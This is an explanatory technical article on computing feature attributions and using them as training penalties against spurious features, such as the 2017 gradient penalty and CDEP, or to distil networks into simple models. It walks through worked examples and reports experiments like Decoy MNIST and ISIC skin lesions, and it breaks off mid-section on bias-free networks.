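# Using feature attributions to improve neural networks and to distil them into simple models

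## What attributions are and the two uses made of them

A feature attribution is a score for how much one feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a patient's record, contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The familiar form is a heat map over a photograph, where bright patches mark the pixels that contributed to the label "dog". People inspect the map to decide whether to trust the model. Researchers also use the scores in further computation. They feed them back into the training of a neural network so that it stops using features it should ignore, and they use them to build a second, much smaller model that approximates the network and that a person can read.

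### Overfitting and spurious features

A neural network is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. It takes an input x made up of features x_1 to x_d and returns a score for each possible label. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small, where the loss averages the error ℓ over n examples with known labels y:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

A network with a low training loss can still predict badly in use, because of either overfitting or spurious features. Overfitting means fitting noise in a small sample. Given fifty patients and ten thousand gene measurements, some gene will track the disease by chance, and a flexible network will probably find it, but that gene won't predict the disease in the next fifty patients. A spurious feature is a real pattern that predicts the label in the training data and in any new data collected the same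 way, but not where people will use the model. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the problem, gives the example of a network that may recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Its medical example is pneumonia detectors that depended on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals.

More data of the same kind cures overfitting, because as the sample grows, its average approaches the population's, and a chance pattern among fifty patients disappears among fifty thousand. But more data doesn't remove a correlation that exists in the population itself. If nine in ten cows in the population stand on grass, about nine in ten will in any large sample, and a network that uses the grass still scores well. Jiang and colleagues write the training objective as an average over groups, each a combination of label and spurious feature (cows on grass, cows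 on sand), and observe that the optimisation does not take the spurious feature into account. A rare group can have a very high error rate and barely change the average, so researchers also report the loss on the worst group.

An ordinary held-out test set doesn't reveal reliance on a spurious feature either, because it comes from the same population as the training data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, rather than a neural network, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One of the words behind its predictions was "Posting", a part of the message header that appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Exposing such a classifier requires a shifted test set, in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated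 with the label as it was in training.

The two failures are less distinct than this suggests. Jiang and colleagues list sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations, and they note that several rules often fit a small dataset equally well, of which training may favour the simplest. More data would settle some of these cases, but it would not help with a pattern that comes from how the data was collected. Correcting such a pattern requires information about which features the network should use, and the loss above has no term for that information.

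### Five ways to compute an attribution

From here on f(x) stands for the score of a single label. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of that score with respect to each feature:

∂f(x)/∂x_i

The gradient with respect to feature i measures how fast the output would change if that feature changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, which show which pixels most affect the score of a class. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

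The gradient's weakness is that it describes the function only at the point x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though x is the only feature. This is usually called saturation.

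Integrated gradients, their remedy, compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Each feature's attribution is its share of the change in output between the baseline and the input. The shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so x gets an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the change in output.

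A drawback of integrated gradients is that someone has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts these methods into one notation, gives the example of the function f = x_1 · x_2 at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because they compare the point with different baselines. For photographs the choice can be harmful, because a black pixel can never receive any attribution when the baseline is black.

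Expected gradients removes the choice by averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EG_i(x) = E( (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i )

where E is the average over random baselines x′ from the dataset and random positions α between 0 and 1. Each feature gets its share of the difference between this input and a typical one. The formula looks like a small change, but it matters a good deal for training. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input. An average can be estimated from random draws, and Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example at each training step was enough, since the errors even out over many steps.

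Grad-CAM is a method for image networks and works on regions instead of pixels. The late layers of a convolutional network hold a stack of feature maps A^k, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the Z positions in the grid, and then add up the weighted maps:

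w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f(x)/∂A^k_ij

heat map = ReLU( Σ_k w_k A^k )

The result marks the regions whose patterns raise the class score. The ReLU discards the negative regions, which probably belong to other classes. The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks of the time, so Grad-CAM could locate a cow but not its ear tag.

LIME needs no gradients at all. It makes many altered copies of one input by deleting words or greying out patches, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model g to the answers. The fit minimises

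Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts remain, and the weight π_x(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of parts that g may use. The coefficients of g are the attributions: they describe the straight-line rule that best imitates the model near this one input. In 2016 a single explanation of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. That is tolerable for inspecting a finished model and hopeless inside a training loop that visits millions of examples.

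These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who trains on attributions therefore has to choose a method, and that choice can affect the result.

### Reliance and faithfulness

Reliance is what matters in the end, meaning how far the network's output changes when a feature is changed. For example, one can replace the grass in a picture of a cow with sand, run the network again, and check whether it still recognises the cow. An attribution is faithful if it matches the network's reliance. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness more broadly as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they insist on separating it from plausibility,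 which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A heat map that closely covers the cow is plausible whether or not the network used the cow, so they rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness.

They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An attribution is an approximation that discards information, so a critic will always find an input where it is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given network, task or range of inputs.

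A common test of attributions is erasure, which deletes the features with the highest scores and should therefore change the model's output. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with holes in it may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. A model's reliance on a feature is therefore harder to measure than to define, and more realistic changes to the input measure it better.

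The difference between a feature's attribution and the network's reliance on it matters more once attributions are used in training. Suppose a spurious feature takes only the values 0 and 1, and the network's output rises steeply between 0.4 and 0.6 and is flat everywhere else. The input gradient for that feature is zero on every training example, so a penalty on the gradient has no effect, yet the output still depends on the feature. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would detect this dependence when the feature is 1, because the path from 0 to 1 crosses the steep part. Low attributions to a spurious feature after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it less, until someone changes the feature and checks whether the output changes.

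### Distillation, fidelity and accuracy

The second use starts from distillation, which Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe in *Explainable Deep Learning* as training a separate "white-box" model to mimic the input-output behaviour of a network. The network is called the teacher and the new model the student. When the aim is understanding, the student should be transparent, meaning small and simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with a handful of non-zero weights.

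A student can be scored on accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels, and on fidelity, which is agreement with the teacher. Jacovi and Goldberg define fidelity as the degree to which the explanation model can mimic the original model's decisions. In a yes-or-no task, for example, a teacher might be right on 90 cases in 100 and the student might agree with it on 95. The student is then right 95 times if the five disagreements all fall on the teacher's mistakes, but only 85 times if they all fall on cases the teacher got right. A student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing where the teacher is wrong. Conversely, a student with perfect fidelity to the newsgroup classifier would inherit its reliance on the word "Posting".

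High fidelity also does not establish that the student makes its predictions for the same reasons as the teacher. One model can recognise cows by the grass and another by the horns, and the two will agree on nearly all ordinary photographs. Inferring the teacher's reasons from the student's requires assuming that models with the same predictions reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that much of the literature relies on this assumption without stating it.

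LIME is itself a small distillation, because it fits a linear student to the teacher's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A student meant to replace or summarise the teacher needs global fidelity, which is much harder to achieve with a model simple enough for people to understand.

### From attributions to a better network or a simpler one

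Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, set the two uses side by side. The first runs from attribution to penalty to retrained network. One computes the network's attributions during training, compares them with a stated target, and adds the discrepancy to the loss:

minimise over θ: L(f_θ(X), y) + λ · L_expl(expl_θ(X), expl_X)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the training inputs X. The second is the attribution penalty, where expl_θ(X) stands for the network's attributions, expl_X for the target, and λ for the penalty's weight. The target often comes from a mask that marks which features of an input should not matter, and it is zero on those features. Singh and colleagues computed their attributions with contextual decomposition, which splits the network's activations into the part due to a chosen group of features and the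 rest.

Using a mask requires knowing which features are spurious. Erion and colleagues showed that the penalty can be any differentiable function of the attributions, so it can instead express an attribution prior, a general preference that doesn't require marking individual inputs. They preferred, for instance, that neighbouring pixels have similar attributions or that a few features account for most of the total. A preference for few features suits small samples, where most apparent patterns are due to chance.

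The second use of attributions is to help build a simpler student model, leaving the teacher unchanged. In Singh and colleagues' example, the student is a linear model on wavelet coefficients, which measure how strongly a short wave-shaped template matches a signal at each time and scale. Their procedure adjusts the template to minimise three terms together: the error in rebuilding the signal from its coefficients, a term that keeps the template a valid wavelet and the coefficients sparse, and γ times the summed absolute attributions of the teacher's output to those coefficients. The last term favours templates for which a few coefficients account for the teacher's output. Other students, such as a decision tree fitted to the teacher's outputs, don't use attributions.

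Setting λ or γ to zero removes the attributions, so the obvious test is to compare results with and without them. This comparison is fairly clean for γ but less so for λ, because almost any extra penalty restrains a network somewhat, and an improvement over λ = 0 might have nothing to do with what the attributions contained. A stricter comparison for λ keeps the penalty but uses a meaningless mask.

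The first use combines two ideas that predate its description in terms of explanation. In 1992 Drucker and LeCun added a term to the training loss that penalised the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. They hoped that a network less sensitive to small input changes would generalise better. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators of film reviews to highlight the passages that justified their verdicts, then trained a text classifier on both these "rationales" and the labels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez later combined the two ideas by penalising gradients only for features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Erion and colleagues count this penalty as the first attribution prior in their broader sense of the term.

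## Penalising the gradient on features marked irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, push a network's input gradient towards zero on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The reasoning is that if the gradient faithfully describes how the network behaves, making the gradient agree with what people know about the task should make the behaviour agree too.

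### The loss, term by term

Suppose there are N training examples with D features each, and K possible labels. For example n, the network outputs a probability ŷ_nk for each label k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The mask A holds a 1 where feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and a 0 elsewhere. Training minimises

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

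The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Multiplying by y_nk leaves only the term for the correct label, so each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. This contribution is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The last term is weight decay, which keeps all the parameters small, whichever features they act on. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001.

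The middle term is the attribution penalty. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the labels and squares the gradient of that sum with respect to each marked feature. Squaring treats increases and decreases alike and penalises large gradients disproportionately. Unmarked features add nothing to the penalty, so unannotated examples can stay in the training set. If the mask is all ones, the penalty shrinks the gradient on every feature. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this is nearly the term Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1992.

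Because the penalty uses the gradients of log-probabilities, it still acts on examples that the network classifies confidently, which late in training is most of them. Suppose there are two labels, and the network computes the probability p of one of them from a score z by the logistic function. The derivative of p with respect to a feature x is p(1 − p)·∂z/∂x, which almost vanishes when p is near 0 or 1. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)·∂z/∂x, which is then almost as large as ∂z/∂x. Ross and colleagues chose the logarithm because it performed best in practice. They also found the sum over labels slightly more stable than the log-probability of the predicted label alone.

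### Why the penalty shrinks gradients

Training could instead reward large gradients on the features that ought to matter. Ross and colleagues rejected this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in many models they should be small far from the decision boundary. For example, a clearly drawn 7 should still be classified as a 7 when one pixel of its stroke gets slightly lighter. Penalising the gradients on irrelevant features avoids this problem because zero is a sensible target for them everywhere.

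Some later evidence supports the choice. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared a penalty on irrelevant regions with a reward for relevant ones, both computed from Grad-CAM maps. On images of clothing with a misleading grey square in one corner, training with the penalty gave 78.6% accuracy on the shifted test set. Training with the reward gave 58.2%, no better than ordinary training. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the reward's accuracy rose by 21 points when the researchers used only half of each mask, so its failure with full masks may have been due to tuning.

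Ross and colleagues penalised the marked features rather than deleting them, which would have been simpler, because even human masks can be imprecise. A soft penalty still lets the network make some use of a feature that an annotator marked by mistake. They also wanted a separate mask for each example, since a feature can be irrelevant in one input and informative in another.

### Why training needs second derivatives

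Training adjusts the parameters θ using the derivative of the loss with respect to θ. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input x, so differentiating it with respect to θ produces mixed second derivatives, ∂²/∂θ∂x. For example, the tiny network f(x) = v · ReLU(u · x) has input gradient v · u when the input to the ReLU is positive. Shrinking this gradient by adjusting u requires its derivative with respect to u, which is v.

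One backward pass computes the input gradient while the software records the computation, and a second backward pass runs through that record. Drucker and LeCun called this double backpropagation. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) describes how gradient penalties need the same record in generative adversarial networks, where one network generates images and another judges them. Friedrich and colleagues found that adding the penalty increased the time for 50 passes through the training data from 96 to 492 seconds.

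That still takes far less time than LIME. In a rough timing on a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation of one small image and 45 microseconds for an input gradient.

### An example with two features

A linear model with two features shows what the penalty does. The label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ equals s plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, so it is informative but imperfect. Feature x₂ equals s exactly in training and −s in the shifted test, so it is spurious. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the sign of the output is its answer. The mask marks x₂ in every example. The derivative of the output with respect to x₂ is w₂ everywhere, so with squared loss in place of cross-entropy, training minimises on average

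(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25·w₁² + λ·w₂²

The first two terms are the prediction error, and the second comes from the noise in x₁. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ = 4λ/(1 + 5λ) and w₂ = 1/(1 + 5λ).

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy on the shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 100% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 99.4% | 93% |
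| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 97% |
| no upper limit | 0.80 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Without a penalty, the model ignores x₁, because x₂ predicts the label perfectly in training and any weight on x₁ would add noise. The model is therefore wrong on every shifted example. As λ grows, weight moves from x₂ to x₁. Accuracy on the shifted examples passes 50% at λ = 0.25, where the two weights are equal, and then rises quickly.

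The fourth column shows the drawback of the penalty. In the limit, the model uses x₁ alone and errs whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time. Someone who was sure that x₂ would always match the label should not accept these errors. The choice of mask therefore depends on an assumption about where people will use the model, and the training data can neither confirm nor refute it.

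The example is also unusually favourable to the method, because in a linear model the gradient equals the model's reliance on the feature. A neural network can rely on a feature even when the gradient on it is small.

### The experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data in which they had planted spurious features. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a variant of the MNIST handwritten digits in which each image has a grey 4 × 4 square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images the square's shade depends on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, but in the test images it is random. The network scored 96% on test images from plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST it scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, so that the penalty applied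 to them, test accuracy returned to the level of plain MNIST.

Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with a convolutional network, averaging over five runs, and also found that the penalty helped. It raised accuracy on the shifted test set from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as the network reached on images without squares. On a version with pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% on images without squares.

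They also ran the stricter comparison with a meaningless mask, an arbitrary rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the square. This gained 3.3 points on digits and 1.4 on clothing, both smaller than the variation between runs, while correct masks gained 19.9 and 31.1 points. So on these images the benefit came from marking the right pixels, and any general restraining effect of the penalty was minor. Masks covering only half of each square still gained 19.6 and 24.2 points, which suggests that annotators needn't be precise.

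People usually discover a spurious feature after they have trained the network, so Friedrich and colleagues also tried switching the penalty on after 50 passes of ordinary training. Accuracy dropped sharply, then recovered despite the squares. But a square in the corner is about the easiest spurious feature to mark. The penalty did not improve accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, and it fails on digits whose colour reveals the label.

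Ross and colleagues built a composite tabular dataset called Iris-Cancer. To each of 100 tumour records with 30 measurements, they added the four measurements of an iris flower, with the species matched to the diagnosis. A network trained on all 34 features averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut this to 81%, which is direct evidence that the network relied on them. After training with those four features masked, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. LIME would have been a poor guide here because it identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

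The researchers used a third, artificial dataset to find out how many masks the method needs. Each image was a 5 × 5 grid of coloured pixels, and two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corners matched, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. Networks trained normally always learned the corner rule. Penalising the gradient on the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule, with a wide range of intermediate settings in which it used a mixture of both.

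Switching the network away from the corner rule took about 1,000 annotated examples, 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch contained some of them. This is probably because, with 50 annotated examples among roughly 20,000 and batches of 256, about half of the batches would otherwise contain none, and those training steps would not discourage the network from using the corner rule. Friedrich and colleagues likewise found that a few dozen masks were enough for the decoy squares.

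Masks can also reduce the need for labelled data. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradient on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Penalising it only on the corners lowered accuracy until the dataset was large enough. With four colours, the corners can match in 4 ways, but three pixels can all differ in 24, so the rule about differing pixels may be harder to learn from a few examples.

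### Choosing the strength of the penalty

People usually choose a setting such as λ by training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same spurious feature as the training data. In the two-feature example, accuracy on the training distribution is highest at λ = 0, so choosing λ this way would remove the penalty.

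Ross and colleagues proposed choosing λ without shifted data, by increasing it until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In most of their experiments this meant λ = 1,000. They found that accuracy on shifted data was highest when the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, and that a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference. A much larger λ makes the penalty outweigh the cross-entropy so heavily that the network guesses at random.

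It matters that the terms are compared at the start of training. In the two-feature example, with both weights starting at 0.1, the terms are initially equal at λ ≈ 64, and training with that value gives a shifted accuracy of 97.7%. When compared after training, they are equal at λ = 0.2, where shifted accuracy is 31%. A successful penalty ends up small because it has removed the gradient, so its final size is a poor guide to whether it was strong enough.

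Experimenters who have a shifted test set often use it to choose λ. Friedrich and colleagues tried values between 0.01 and 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, so their scores depend on information that a practitioner would lack. They acknowledged that such a test set may not be available in real problems. The 2017 penalty was the most stable of the methods they compared across that range, so the choice of λ matters less for it than for the others.

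A good choice of λ doesn't guarantee a large gain, either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured patch, a matching background or an overall colour cast. They too chose λ by accuracy on the shifted test, but their attribution penalties gained at most 1.6 points on average. Unlike the 2017 term, their version rescales the gradients in each image to a fixed total and sums them without squaring. Their penalty was also sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, which is too weak by the 2017 rule. They considered their range of λ sufficient because small values already moved the attributions and larger ones added little.

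Other methods against spurious features have the same difficulty. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several of them, though not the 2017 penalty, using validation data with the same strong correlation as the training data. Too few validation examples broke the correlation to choose settings reliably. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, many methods did worse than ordinary training when researchers selected models by average validation accuracy.

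One remedy is to look for the rare exceptions automatically. Examples that break the correlation are more common among those on which an ordinarily trained network has a high loss. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) therefore uses such a network's predictions to split the validation data into groups, and selects models using those groups instead of hand-made labels. This requires some exceptions. In Decoy MNIST the shade matches the digit in every training image, so validation images drawn the same way would contain none. With masks for the validation images, one could still overwrite the marked pixels with random values and measure accuracy on the altered images, at least where the spurious feature is easy to replace.

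### Finding another explanation without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which features are spurious. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds the masks from the networks' own gradients:

1. Train a network with an empty mask, A₀ = 0.
2. In each training example, mark the features whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest gradient in that example. These marks form A₁.
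3. Train a new network from the same data with the mask A₁.
4. Mark the features on which the new network has large gradients, add them to the existing mask, and train again.

They often set c to 0.67, which marked 2% to 5% of the gradient components at a time. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the attributions no longer change. A person who knows the subject then inspects the resulting networks and picks one. In the two-feature example, the first model has weights (0, 1), so the procedure marks x₂. With a strong penalty, the next model has weights close to (0.8, 0).

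On the coloured grids, the first network used the corner rule, the second used the top-row rule, and the third did no better than chance, as expected with only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored accuracy to the level of plain MNIST, although by the last repetition some networks had begun to use the squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy, higher test accuracy and smaller gradients on the flower measurements. The results were less useful on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the influential words changed from one network to the next, training accuracy mostly stayed high, and test accuracy was unstable.

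The procedure produces candidate models, and the expert chooses among them. Validation accuracy can't be used to make that choice, for the same reason that it can't be used to choose λ. In the two-feature example, choosing by validation accuracy would select the first model, which is wrong on every shifted example.

It can also fail to produce different candidates. Ross gives the case of two classes in a plane, one in the upper right quarter and one in the lower left. Either coordinate alone separates them, but a network typically learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both gradients are then large, the mask fills with ones at once, and every later network gets the same uniform penalty. His remedy is to train the networks together and add, for each pair of networks with gradients v and w at the same input, the squared cosine of the angle between them:

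(v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. When two networks were trained with it, one learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one.

*Next2You* (2021), which uses properties of a radio channel to detect whether devices are in the same place, applies a cruder version of the idea. It averages the gradients over all examples, removes the most important features altogether and trains a new network, which has to classify the data without them.

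## Penalties built on other attribution methods

The input gradient is quick to compute, but a penalty on it can miss the dependence that researchers want to remove, because saturation can make the gradient zero for a feature that the network uses. The gradient also scores each feature separately. In a picture of a coloured digit, one pixel reveals the colour, but it takes many pixels to show the shape. Penalising the gradients of single pixels discourages the network from using either colour or shape. Finally, training with a gradient penalty requires second derivatives, which take time and memory. Researchers have therefore tried the same kind of penalty with other attributions.

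### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores a group S of features chosen in advance. James Murdoch and colleagues devised it in 2018 for LSTMs, networks that read text word by word, and Chandan Singh and colleagues extended it to convolutional networks. The method runs the input through the network once and splits every activation into a sum β + γ, where β is the part due to S and γ is the rest.

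1. At the input, β holds the values of the features in S and zeros elsewhere, and γ holds the other features.
2. A linear layer with weights W and bias b multiplies each part by W and divides the bias in proportion to their sizes:

   β_new = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

   γ_new = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

3. A ReLU gives the group whatever it would have output if the rest had been absent, and the remainder goes to γ:

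   β_new = ReLU(β)

   γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

4. After the last layer, β is the group's score for each label.

The rules for the bias and the ReLU are conventions, since other splits would also add up to the activation.

Contextual decomposition can detect a feature's contribution even where the gradient is zero. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(5x − 2) − ReLU(5x − 3) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and is flat elsewhere, so its gradient at x = 1 is zero. Contextual decomposition assigns both biases to x, the only feature. At x = 1 the two ReLUs output 3 and 2, so x gets a score of 3 − 2 = 1, the network's whole output.

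Now let a second feature replace the constants, so that f = ReLU(5x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(5x₁ − 3x₂). When both features can only be 0 or 1, the output is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), contextual decomposition gives x₁ alone a score of 5 − 5 = 0, x₂ alone a score of 0, and the pair a score of 1. These scores correctly describe an interaction, but a penalty on the score of x₁ alone would not stop the network from using x₁, so the choice of which groups to penalize matters a great deal.

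Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, turned these scores into a penalty called CDEP, for contextual decomposition explanation penalization. It adds to the cross-entropy

λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_i, S) − t_iS‖₁

where t_iS is the target for group S in example i, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the labels. Before the comparison, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a region that the network should ignore, the user sets the target to zero.

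### What CDEP achieved

The most realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, 2,282 of them malignant. About half of the benign photographs, but none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch beside the lesion. Rieger and colleagues marked the patches with a program that divided each photograph into segments and picked those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. They then trained the last layers of a network that already recognised everyday objects.

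| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

AUC is the chance that the network scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of malignant predictions that are correct. CDEP scored highest on every measure, but it beat dropping the patched images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1, averaged over three runs. Dropping the images also doesn't require adding a penalty or choosing λ.

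The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it. Rieger and colleagues only had enough memory to train with batches of 16 images, the loss overflowed at a higher learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

The test images also leave out the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, because the collection has none. The patched lesions are probably easier to classify even without the patches, since the network trained without any patched images improved almost as much when they were included. The rise in AUC from 0.87 to 0.93 with patched images is therefore weak evidence of reliance on patches. The penalty affected only the use of patches. The network trained with CDEP still used rulers, which appear in roughly 13% of the malignant photographs and 5% of the benign ones.

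CDEP had a clearer advantage on ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the test images have inverted colours. Rieger and colleagues sampled single pixels and penalised their scores, which discourages the use of colour but leaves larger groups of pixels, and therefore shapes, unpenalised. Over thirty runs, test accuracy was 0.2% with ordinary training, 0.2% with the gradient penalty and 31.0% with CDEP. With a penalty on expected gradients, accuracy reached 10.0%, which is chance level, and only when the penalty was so strong that the network always gave the same answer.

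So scoring groups helps where the spurious feature and the real one occupy the same pixels, but the network still falls short of one that recognised digits by shape, which would get nearly all of them right. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would solve the task completely. CDEP had no advantage on Decoy MNIST, with its grey corner squares, where it reached 97.2% accuracy, against 97.8% for expected gradients and 99.0% for the gradient penalty.

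For text, they planted words in film reviews and trained an LSTM to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In one version, every positive sentence contained the word "text" and every negative one "video". CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. In another version, "a" and "the" indicated the class in 27% of sentences, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. In the last version, "he" and "she" indicated the class in about 2% of sentences, and accuracy on test sentences containing these pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%. These are large gains, but CDEP wasn't compared with any other penalty, and without a network trained on clean reviews, the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy it recovered. Deleting the planted words would again have been a simple alternative.

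A penalty can also push a feature's attribution towards a target other than zero. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to increase the importance of race in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. An ordinary network wrongly classed 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 22% of white defendants who did not. Hiding race changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, because other features differ between the groups. Using CDEP lowered the rates to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy. The improvement over hiding race is only suggestive, because there were five runs with a spread of about 4 points.

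### What the attributions cost

Contextual decomposition computes its scores on the way forward through the network, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to train on them. Rieger and colleagues argued that CDEP should therefore be faster and use much less memory than gradient penalties. Their own measurements on Decoy MNIST show the opposite for memory, and for speed CDEP beat only expected gradients:

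| Penalty | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradient | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |

This was a tiny network, and the proportions would change with a larger one. When most layers are frozen, as with the skin lesions, CDEP doesn't need gradients for those layers. In that experiment, the gradient penalty ran short of memory, not CDEP. But the computation CDEP needs also grows with the number of groups, since each group needs its own pass. Scoring all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit separately would take 784 passes, so Rieger and colleagues only sampled pixels.

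Integrated gradients capture some effects that the plain gradient misses, but they need many gradient computations per input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, cite a text classifier that took thirty times as long to train with a penalty on its integrated gradients. Expected gradients take far less computation with one random draw per training step, but Hesse and colleagues dispute that one draw is enough. In their experiments, penalties based on a single draw were less effective than those based on exact integrated gradients.

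Their solution is to change the network by removing the bias from every layer. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output of each linear layer by α. ReLU and max pooling preserve this scaling, so for the whole network

f(αx) = α · f(x)

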